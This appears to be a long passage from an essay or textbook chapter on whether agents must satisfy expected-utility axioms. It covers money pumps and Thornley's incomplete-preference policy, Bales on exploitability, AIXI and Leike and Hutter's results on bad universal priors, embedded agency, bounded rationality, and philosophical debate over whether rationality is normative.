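A Dutch book, often mentioned alongside money pumps, is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone is 61% confident that a claim is true and 40% confident that it is false. If she bets at those odds, she will pay 61p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends £1.01 to get £1. In general, an agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A related argument applies to agents that respond to new evidence by any rule other than conditionalisation, the standard way to revise probabilities.

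Dutch book arguments apply to beliefs, not preferences. The diner might assign consistent probabilities to everything and still pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, so no Dutch book argument can establish any of the four axioms.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer to showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid losing out. It is about rules for choosing an action after making an observation. A rule is dominated if some other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a rule is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

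### The egg and the wedding album

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies, although AI safety researchers had cited theorems as proof of this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't mention dominated strategies. Thornley concentrated on the completeness axiom because an agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected-utility maximiser, and because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness.

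An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. In Thornley's example, someone is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would make her prefer that pile. If she still has no preference after we add the dollar, she has a preferential gap.

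Making her choose doesn't reveal the difference, since she will pick something either way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers always make people choose when collecting the preference data they use to align AI systems. A fully rational person with gaps in her preferences can then appear to be making mistakes.

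A simple money pump can exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. She prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus one dollar (A−), but has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. She starts with A. A dealer offers to swap it for B and then, if she accepts, to swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has the egg back and has lost a dollar. If she decides on each swap by tossing a coin, she makes both a quarter of the time.

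Unlike the diner, whose preferences led her to pay, the egg's owner doesn't have to make both swaps. She could keep the egg, or swap it for the album and keep that. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent could adopt a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the owner has given up the egg (A), she won't take A−. She can keep the album (B) without acting against any preference, because she didn't prefer A− to B.

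Thornley needs three assumptions to ensure that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences. Her strict preferences must be transitive, she must know in advance what trades she will face, and she must be able to reason backwards. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y, which she likes less than X, and Z. The policy tells her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z, but then, by transitivity, she would also like Z less than X. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, and so would have taken X.

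The assumption that she knows the offers in advance is demanding. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a later forum post, imagines a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds all the others worse, and refuses them because of the policy. If she would rather marry one of them than stay single, the policy has left her worse off. Thornley could reply that this happens because she does not know the future, not because of her preferences. That is a fair defence of incomplete preferences, but real agents seldom know what they will be offered, so the policy is less attractive as a practical rule.

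*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the use of expected utility theory in AI alignment, credits Petersen (2023) with formalising the same defence as a rule for sequences of choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

### Four offers for the egg

Gustafsson had already recognised that the simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the dealer may end up merely trading an album for an egg. He constructs another, the Precaution Money Pump, which he thinks does force the agent into being exploited. In the egg and album case, the dealer first asks the agent for $1 to leave her alone with the egg. If she refuses, he asks for $2. If she refuses again, he offers the album for the egg, and if she refuses that, he offers the same album with a scratched cover. By refusing all four offers, she would keep the egg for nothing.

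She has gaps between the egg and either album, even after small payments, so she might accept or refuse the scratched one. If she refuses the undamaged album, she risks ending up with the scratched one and can't get anything she prefers to the undamaged one. So if she is cautious, she will accept the undamaged album. If she is asked for $2, she is therefore choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Refusing to pay $1 thus puts her at risk of paying $2, again with no prospect of anything she prefers, so she pays the dollar.

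Thornley's policy would also protect her here. If she has refused the undamaged album, she won't accept a scratched one, and if she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2. With those risks gone, she has no reason to pay. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to stick to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it would block his argument, but he denies that there is one. By the time the dealer offers the scratched album, the undamaged one is no longer available, and it is hard to see why having refused it earlier should make it irrational to take the scratched one.

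This is plausible as a claim about rationality, though his argument for completeness rests on ten assumptions, and several are open to doubt. It doesn't help much in predicting what machines will do, because an agent that remembers what it has refused and acts accordingly keeps its egg whether or not rationality requires this. Thornley needs only that advanced agents might follow such a policy, and engineers could presumably build one that does.

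Some critics reply that the policy gradually makes preferences complete. After giving up the egg for the album, the woman behaves as though she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. An agent that has made many choices might end up behaving much like one with complete preferences. How closely it does so probably depends on how often it meets options resembling the ones it has refused.

### What remains once completeness is granted

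Other critics thought that Thornley had overstated the importance of a missing premise. They pointed out that the complete class theorem does imply that an agent maximises expected utility if it has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, and that English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions. One critic supplied a small theorem about an agent with a definite price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves can bring the agent back to where it began with a net loss, its preferences can't be circular. But as this critic acknowledged, an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences.

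A commenter on Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* thought completeness was quite a reasonable assumption, and challenged him to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacks it. The demand is reasonable, and some researchers want to build AI systems that have incomplete preferences by design. But even if Thornley couldn't describe such a system, completeness would still be an unproven assumption.

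*Let's look for coherence theorems* tests the general claim with a game. You can pass and get 0, or play and name a whole number. If you name the hidden number you get −1, and if you name any other number you get 1. Passing is undominated, since any number you name might be the hidden one. But passing doesn't maximise expected utility, whatever your probabilities and utilities are. Suppose losing is worse than passing by a, and winning is better by b. Naming a number is better than passing if the chance that it's the hidden one is below b/(a + b). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some number must be unlikely enough.

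The example depends on having infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten, all equally likely, passing would maximise expected utility for anyone who considers losing more than nine times as bad as winning is good. So the game refutes the claim in its general form but gives little reason to think that agents in ordinary, finite situations can do without expected utility. Another commenter objected that a person who turns down every bet, however good the odds, is surely doing something wrong. The post's author replied that this assumes odds exist, which the theorem was supposed to establish.

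Later work has tended to make more modest claims. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent whose actions have fully predictable results, and assigns value only to the state of the world at some final time. Without this restriction, any behaviour could be explained by attaching utility to each step, but the restriction assumes that the agent cares only about the final state.

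### When being exploitable is cheap

Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and he says he doesn't aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. In his view, whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to encounter, so preferences are irrational if even one possible money pump could exploit them, even if nobody will ever operate it. Omohundro is predicting how machines will behave, so the likelihood of meeting a money pump matters a great deal to his argument.

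Adam Bales examined the predictive version in 2023 and rejected it. He began with continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. Gustafsson's closest attempt concerns people who wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, in exchange for a minor benefit. Such a person will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. She gets a little more safety for her penny, so she doesn't lose it for nothing, even if the price seems excessive. Bales suggests that an AI system designed to promote wellbeing might behave in the same way if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

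An agent loses nothing from exploitation that is purely hypothetical. To money-pump an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. If an AI system has circular preferences about rare minerals, only somebody with access to those minerals can profit. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from the ways people usually exploit one another. Fraudsters lie to their victims, employers use economic power, and investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than the people they trade with.

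Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort of making an AI system consistent could instead go into teaching it about the stock market, which might save it more money. A system may also have reasons of its own not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences has to lack one of these, so it might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying to make things worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that an agent with limited computing power might be able to satisfy the axioms only by giving up on doing even approximately well by its original utility function.

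Bales also observes that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Consider a board of three directors, Alice, Bob and Carol, who each have transitive preferences. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Z over X, so the board's preferences are circular. Many companies decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, so either circular preferences seldom do much harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. The example doesn't show how often boards have circular preferences, and a board that rarely has them has little reason to change its rules.

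Language models are a more direct example. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that language models' inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences leave them open to Dutch books and money pumps. People still find these models useful. That could change as AI systems handle more money and attract people who want to take it, which is the kind of pressure Omohundro had in mind.

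Bales keeps a weaker conclusion, that the work of making AI systems capable will probably push them towards behaving like agents that can't be exploited, especially in situations that they are likely to encounter or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. They may still not come very close. If a trading program loses money to the same trick every week, its developers will notice and probably fix the weakness. But the program could keep a circular preference indefinitely if only an elaborate series of offers that nobody makes would expose it.

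## AIXI and the problem of limited computation

An agent that keeps falling for the same trick may lack the time or memory to notice it. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent that has no such limits on computation and called it AIXI. It maximises its expected reward even though it starts out knowing nothing about its environment. Nobody can build AIXI, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

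### How AIXI chooses

AIXI interacts with its environment over a lifetime of m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb. It then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. AIXI's utility is its total reward.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. These weights make up the Solomonoff prior (a prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it has any evidence). The mathematician Ray Solomonoff used such weights in the 1960s to predict sequences. AIXI discards any program that makes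 a wrong prediction.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent on one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The condition on q selects the programs that would print a given history of observations and rewards if AIXI took a given series of actions. The early part of that history has already happened, so only programs that fit the past count. The sum of their weights gives the history's likelihood relative to other histories. The bracket contains the reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. The remaining sums average this reward over everything AIXI might observe, and the maxima assume that it will take the best action in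 every later cycle. Sums and maxima alternate because AIXI sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. "Arg max" makes the formula return the best action now, rather than that action's value.

Suppose AIXI has one move left, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. One is 3 bits long and the other 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalise to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

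| | Reward if the 3-bit program is right (0.8) | Reward if the 5-bit program is right (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Go right | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

AIXI goes left.

When more moves remain, AIXI may choose an action with a lower expected immediate reward because of what it would learn. If left instead gives 1 under both programs, going left teaches AIXI nothing. With one move remaining, AIXI still goes left, for an expected reward of 1 against 0.6. With three moves remaining, it goes right first. There is a 0.8 chance that right gives nothing, in which case AIXI then goes left twice and ends with 2, and a 0.2 chance that right gives 3 each time, for a total of 9. The expected total is 3.4, against 3 for always going left. Hutter didn't have to add any curiosity to the formula to get this behaviour.

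### A change of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language that swaps the two lengths, the probabilities in the table swap too. Going right is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and going left 0.2, so AIXI goes right, even though its evidence and goal are the same as before.

The choice of universal language hardly matters for pure prediction. Any universal language can run programs from another using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language alters program lengths by at most a constant. When the sequence follows a computable rule, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior then makes at most a limited number of extra mistakes. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent finds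 out only what its own actions led to.

Their most striking construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish. In a suitably chosen language, a very short program describes a world that looks ordinary as long as the agent obeys the rule, and pays 0 forever once it disobeys. While AIXI obeys, this program predicts the same things as its ordinary expectations, so nothing it sees can count against the program. Rewards run from 0 to 1 here. If the program keeps a probability of about 0.91, disobeying can be worth at most about 0.09 to AIXI, even if it would in fact pay 1 every time. AIXI will therefore obey for as long as it expects obedience to pay more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter give the example of a rule that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. An AIXI attached to this rule earns an average of 1/3, and it would do better by tossing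 a coin. (An AIXI that cares only about its next reward escapes, because no threat about the future can deter it.)

Another of their priors makes every action look equally good throughout a finite life, because the environment in effect scrambles the agent's actions before responding to them. They also prove that for any policy, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one over a finite life. This resembles the earlier result that even a rock maximises some utility function, but here what the agent wants is fixed and we choose its prior.

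Leike and Hutter's results undermine the claims that researchers had made for AIXI's optimality. AIXI is Pareto optimal, as claimed, but so is every other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever a rival acts differently, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the original action and 0 forever after the rival's. Researchers had also claimed that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. This holds only if the test and the agent use the same language. Otherwise AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score, and an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest. Hutter's earlier exposition,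 *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, but the choice of language is an adjustable parameter.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these languages are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. One could require it to translate easily to and from a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference. The dogmatic language also need not be very different from the ordinary one. For a threshold of one in a thousand instead of 0.1, a program of about ten bits is enough to run the ordinary language on the dogmatic one, although translating in the other direction takes a longer program. The intuition that these priors are silly is surely right, but it comes from what we already know about the world, and AIXI was supposed to work without that knowledge.

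With extra exploration, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore eventually does nearly as well, on average over time, as the best policy would from the situations the agent reaches, whichever language it uses. To do this, it must sometimes take actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since every policy does equally badly once there is no way out.

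### Why nobody can run AIXI, and why it leaves itself out

Applying AIXI's formula requires knowing what every program would print. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can distinguish these from slow ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives this as the reason that AIXI is incomputable. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses at the next action that would eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

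Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. It is still far too slow to use, since there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. It is also vulnerable to strange priors, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one that stops it from taking any action.

Even with an infinitely fast computer, AIXI would have another problem, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating her. A robot controlled by AIXI would have no hypothesis in which its own circuits are part of the world and obey the same physics as everything else. This is partly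 because AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains AIXI isn't computable.

The same gap appears when two such agents meet. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why it is hard to close. Suppose each of two players lists the strategies the other might use and works out the best response to that list. That response may be missing from the other player's list. Adding it changes what the other player expects, and so changes that player's best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. To escape this loop, we need a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a class the grain of truth problem.

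### Attempts to put the agent back into the world

The simplest repair is to let the same programs predict both the agent's actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. They test it on an environment where action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 0. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. However, the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one also allows it to learn any deterministic environment.

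A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that researchers introduced in 2015. It answers questions about how likely a program is to print 1, even if the program can itself consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false, so the oracle answers yes half the time, which makes the two outcomes equally likely. Because the oracle may randomise in borderline cases like this, agents that use it can have consistent beliefs about themselves and each other.

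*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor using reflective oracles can learn part of a pattern. For example, it can learn that every even bit repeats the bit before it, even if the odd bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff prediction can fail at this task, which is why joint AIXI can fail to learn that its reward copies its action.

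Treating the agent as part of the world can also change which action is best. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, because it gets 2 more by defecting if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues propose predicts its own actions along with everything else. It takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem. Assuming unlimited computing power and maximisation of expected reward can't settle it, because both agents meet those assumptions.

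*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) departs further from Hutter's design by describing an agent that neither models its environment nor plans ahead. The agent considers many rules for predicting how much reward will follow each action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that if its rules include the true one, the agent eventually comes as close as we like to the best reward still available. Hutter's AIXI provably lacks this property, since it never acts at random. The requirement that the rules include the true one is another grain-of-truth condition, because the true rule depends on the agent's own behaviour. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to satisfy it.

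These repairs do little to reduce the amount of computation AIXI needs. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, partly because a program that ran forever could approximate the oracle. But they still call the agent's unbounded computing power a serious limitation.

### Agents with a limited budget for thought

In 1913, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. Chess is a contest only between agents that can't work out which of these is true. Two ideal agents would know, so before the first move they would agree a draw or one of them would resign, as the chapter *Bounded Rationality* in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out.

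Even much smaller problems become unmanageable. The same chapter describes a robot with opinions about 50 yes-or-no questions. There are over 1,000 trillion possible combinations of answers, and in general the robot needs a probability and a utility for each combination. It needs far fewer numbers if the questions are unrelated, but questions can be related. For example, whether it is warm outside affects how likely the window is to be open.

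Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no method solves it quickly enough as it grows. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for planning in a standard kind of fully known environment, but not for finding the exact best plan when the agent is unsure how the environment works or what state it is in. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have used such results to criticise models of the mind. A common defence of these models is that people only approximate the ideal calculation. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij replied that even approximating the right answer is intractable in general for Bayesian inference. They concluded that a plausible model has to specify which restricted problems people face. These arguments assume that certain problems have no fast general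 solution, which is widely believed but unproved.

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, suggested in the 1950s that people don't look for the best option. They satisfice, which means that they search until they find something good enough and then take it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a version of this with a million options, most of them mediocre. The utilities were the squares of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their agent looked at options in random order and was more likely to accept better ones. We can see the trade-off more easily with a fixed standard, if we suppose that looking at each option costs 0.001 in utility:

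| The agent takes | Options it looks at, on average | Average utility | Utility minus the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first option in the top 10% | 10 | 0.903 | 0.893 |
| The first option in the top 3% | 33 | 0.970 | 0.937 |
| The first option in the top 1% | 100 | 0.990 | 0.890 |
| The best of all | 1,000,000 | 1.000 | −999 |

Raising the standard from the top 3% to the top 1% gains 0.02 but loses about 0.067 to extra thought, so it isn't worth doing. Doubling the number of options would double the thought needed to find the very best one, but would make no difference to the satisficer if good options stayed equally common.

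The agent in the table knows how utilities are distributed, and someone has worked out that 3% is a sensible standard. Working this out itself would take the agent more thought, and so would deciding how much thought to give it. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress by evaluating programs instead of decisions. On their definition, a program is bounded optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility in that environment. The agent can run such a program without knowing that it is a good one, although it may be very hard for the designers to establish that it is.

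A good program for a limited machine can violate the axioms. Suppose a shopper is comparing kettles priced at £10, £11 and £12, and each is worth £1.10 more to her than the one before. Her rule is to take the better kettle if the prices are within £1.50 of each other, and otherwise the cheaper one. She takes the £11 kettle over the £10 one and the £12 kettle over the £11 one, but the £10 kettle over the £12 one, so her choices are circular. Only the last choice is a mistake, and it costs her 20p. If calculating properly would take 50p worth of her time, she does better with the rule. Another rule that needs little calculation might do better still, but the best such rule isn't guaranteed to be transitive.

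Limited computation also affects beliefs. An ideal agent is certain of the prime factors of 82,717, while a limited one needs some degree of confidence in an answer it hasn't checked. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one approach, logical induction, which treats mathematical statements like shares whose prices are the agent's probabilities. These prices must not allow unlimited profits to any trader who computes reasonably fast and risks a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book, which a limited agent can't do because it can't notice all the inconsistencies in its beliefs at once. It only has to correct the ones that such a trader could keep exploiting.

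The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths study people this way, using a method they call resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies a problem, the mental operations available and the time and effort each takes, then finds the best way of using those operations and compares it with what people do. For example, people who see an irrelevant number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it. On a resource-rational account, they start from the number and adjust it in steps, stopping when a further step would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth.

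This makes sense of some apparent mistakes, but it could excuse too much. For any behaviour, there is some utility function that fits it. Similarly, a researcher who can decide how much time or effort each step of reasoning takes after seeing the behaviour can make that behaviour look like the best use of limited resources. The account is informative only if these estimates are made independently, for instance by timing each step, and then predict what people do when time is short.

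### Whether real agents approach AIXI

Ortega and colleagues' theory gives some support to the view that perfect maximisation is a limit which real agents approach. Their agent has default probabilities Q for its actions, and moving away from these uses up its limited capacity to process information. It chooses new probabilities P to maximise

Σ P(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where U(x) is the expected utility of action x and α measures how much capacity the agent has. The solution makes P(x) proportional to Q(x) · e^(αU(x)). Suppose left is worth 0.8 and right 0.6, as in AIXI's first choice, and the agent has no default preference. With α = 5 it goes left 73% of the time, and with α = 50 practically always. As α grows without limit, it becomes a perfect maximiser.

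Hutter reports that one approximation of AIXI learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues say that some algorithms are guaranteed to approach AIXI as their computing power increases. They also argue that training a large model to predict huge amounts of text can count as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method. But they admit that brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each further improvement, and that AIXI theory isn't the main source of recent progress in AI.

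This evidence mostly concerns performance. Two agents can approach the same score with very different designs, and Kim and Lee's agent, which doesn't plan at all, shows that this is possible even with unlimited computing power. When computing power is scarce, the best design might be a collection of rules like the shopper's, and its circular choices would then be part of what makes it good. More computing power could remove them, but only where it makes calculation worthwhile. There is also more than one limit, because each universal language has its own AIXI, and Leike and Hutter's results show that two of them may behave quite differently throughout their lifetimes.

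Hutter defined AIXI as an expected-utility maximiser, so it gives no evidence that capable agents become maximisers. It can, however, help to identify which problems come from a lack of computing power. Dependence on a prior is not one of them, because AIXI has unlimited computation and still depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter's argument about this dependence also extends to many other kinds of Bayesian agent. AIXI's successes are harder to transfer to limited agents, because they may rely on resources that such agents lack.

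As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is an upper limit only on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. No agent gets more expected reward by that measure, but another agent may well do better in any particular environment. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain placed in human society. It would have to learn to see, speak and move from scratch, and he expects that without a teacher it would run out of battery.

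## Whether the axioms are norms for every agent

The shopper who compares kettles by a quick rule makes circular choices, which break the transitivity axiom, but she may still do better with the rule than she would by calculating. It is less clear that she has done anything wrong, because a requirement can be a norm in two senses. It can set a standard of correctness, or it can be something people have a reason to follow. Broome illustrates the difference in *Reasons and rationality* with an example from fashion. Fashion prescribes that men do not wear bell-bottom trousers, so a man who wears them is incorrect by the standards of fashion, but he may or may not have a reason to follow those standards. The four axioms also set a standard of correctness, and the dispute is about whether agents have a reason to meet it.

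Philosophers have looked for that reason in the agent's own ends, in what it takes to be an agent, and in the capacity to reflect. Some AI researchers look instead to the job a system does.

### Frustrating one's own ends

An agent that breaks the axioms can end up with less of what it wants, like the diner who paid three pennies for a slice she already had. This is the best argument for a universal norm, because it depends only on the agent's own preferences and so applies equally to a person and a machine. It supports some axioms better than others. Thornley's policy protects an agent with preferential gaps from such losses, and according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. They require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without breaking another axiom. The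 woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album meets this requirement, but the car buyer doesn't, because circular preferences already break an axiom.

The argument assumes that an agent has reason to pursue its ends. Suppose a man plans to poison his neighbour's dog. If intending an end gave him a reason to take the means, he could give himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill the dog. Niko Kolodny used this kind of "bootstrapping" objection in "Why Be Rational?" (2005), where he concluded that we have no reason to comply with rational requirements as such. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some norms also direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, an agent that has only preferences is under no such requirement.

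One repair is to say that rationality requires the man either to take the means or to give up the end. He can comply by leaving the dog alone, so his plan no longer gives him a reason to buy poison. The axioms already have this form, since transitivity forbids a combination of preferences without specifying which preference to drop. But we still need a reason to avoid the combination.

Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, is unconvinced by Kolodny. He finds it plausible that we have a reason to be rational, but can't find an argument for it. His most promising argument is that being rational helps people achieve what they ought to. This fails for individual requirements. If you falsely believe that you ought not to sell your car, rationality requires you to intend to keep it, and you will probably fail to do what you ought to do. It is more plausible that people ought to have what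 Broome calls the rational faculty, the dispositions and abilities that cause them to satisfy many rational requirements. But a reason to have the faculty isn't automatically a reason for everything it causes. Someone may have every reason to take a drug that cures her disease but makes her unsteady on her feet, and still have no reason to be unsteady.

Even the reason to have the faculty depends on how the world works. Broome imagines "quirky worlds" in which people who believe whatever comes into their heads, and do whatever they feel like, achieve much of what they ought to, while rational people don't. People there presumably have no reason to be rational. The kettle shop is a small-scale example, because a disposition to choose transitively would leave the shopper worse off. If we defend coherence by its usefulness, then its authority varies with the agent and its surroundings.

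Broome suggests that we criticise people for being irrational because a lapse is evidence that they lack the rational faculty, or at least lack it in the highest degree. This is a sensible account of how we treat one another, but it is harder to apply to a machine, since we would first have to know which faculty the machine ought to have.

Kolodny instead explains coherence as merely a by-product of responding correctly to reasons. Broome replies with a case in which a woman has reasons to go to Paris and reasons to stay away, and neither set outweighs the other. She could then intend to go and intend not to go without ignoring any reason. Having both intentions might even help her, by making her prepare for either outcome. Broome thinks she is still not fully rational, while Kolodny would give up the idea that she must be irrational. Choosing between the egg and the album has the same structure,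 so whether coherence has any authority over incomparable goods partly depends on who is right about this case. Broome also points out that people often can't respond to their reasons without reasoning, and that they can reason equally well from good and bad intentions.

Benjamin Kiesewetter finds it unclear what it would mean to posit requirements that nobody has a reason to follow, according to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*. The comparison with fashion gives such requirements a clear enough meaning, but it also makes them much less important.

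### Interpreting something as an agent

Donald Davidson asked what must be true before we can say that a creature has preferences, and he compared preference with length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would conclude that we weren't measuring length. Similarly, an observer who seems to find circular preferences in an agent may have misunderstood what the agent is choosing between. On this view, transitivity is part of what "prefers" means, so it needs no further justification as a rule for agents to follow.

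David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) describes an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed that the interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires by which Karl's actions maximise expected utility. This requirement alone leaves far too many interpretations, since some utility function fits even a rock. Lewis also proposed a principle of charity, by which the interpreter should ascribe to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that someone with his life history ought to have. Armstrong and Mindermann's later results show why an interpreter needs a principle of this kind. But charity relies on judgments about what there is reason to believe and want, so Lewis's interpreter can't apply economic rationality to Karl without also using a reason-based standard.

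Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. Tracing a chess computer's circuits is usually a hopeless way to predict its next move, and it is much easier to ask what the best move would be for a player who wants to win. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way has beliefs and desires, and we can assess how rational it is.

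Melis and Monsó object that, on Dennett's view, even a thermostat has a belief about the room's temperature and a desire to keep it within limits. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case. He observed that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank, so little about it ties its belief to heat. The richer a system's connections with the world, the fewer interpretations fit it. This is a good answer to the charge that his view makes all agents alike, but it gives a scale with no obvious point at which norms begin to apply.

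Melis and Monsó's deeper worry is that we can explain what a thermostat does without mentioning beliefs. In their example, physiology explains each muscle movement involved in catching a ball, but to explain why a woman caught the ball, we have to mention that she saw it and wanted it. Dennett might reply that mentioning beliefs and desires is useful in both cases. The disagreement is then about whether usefulness is enough, and better predictions can't settle it.

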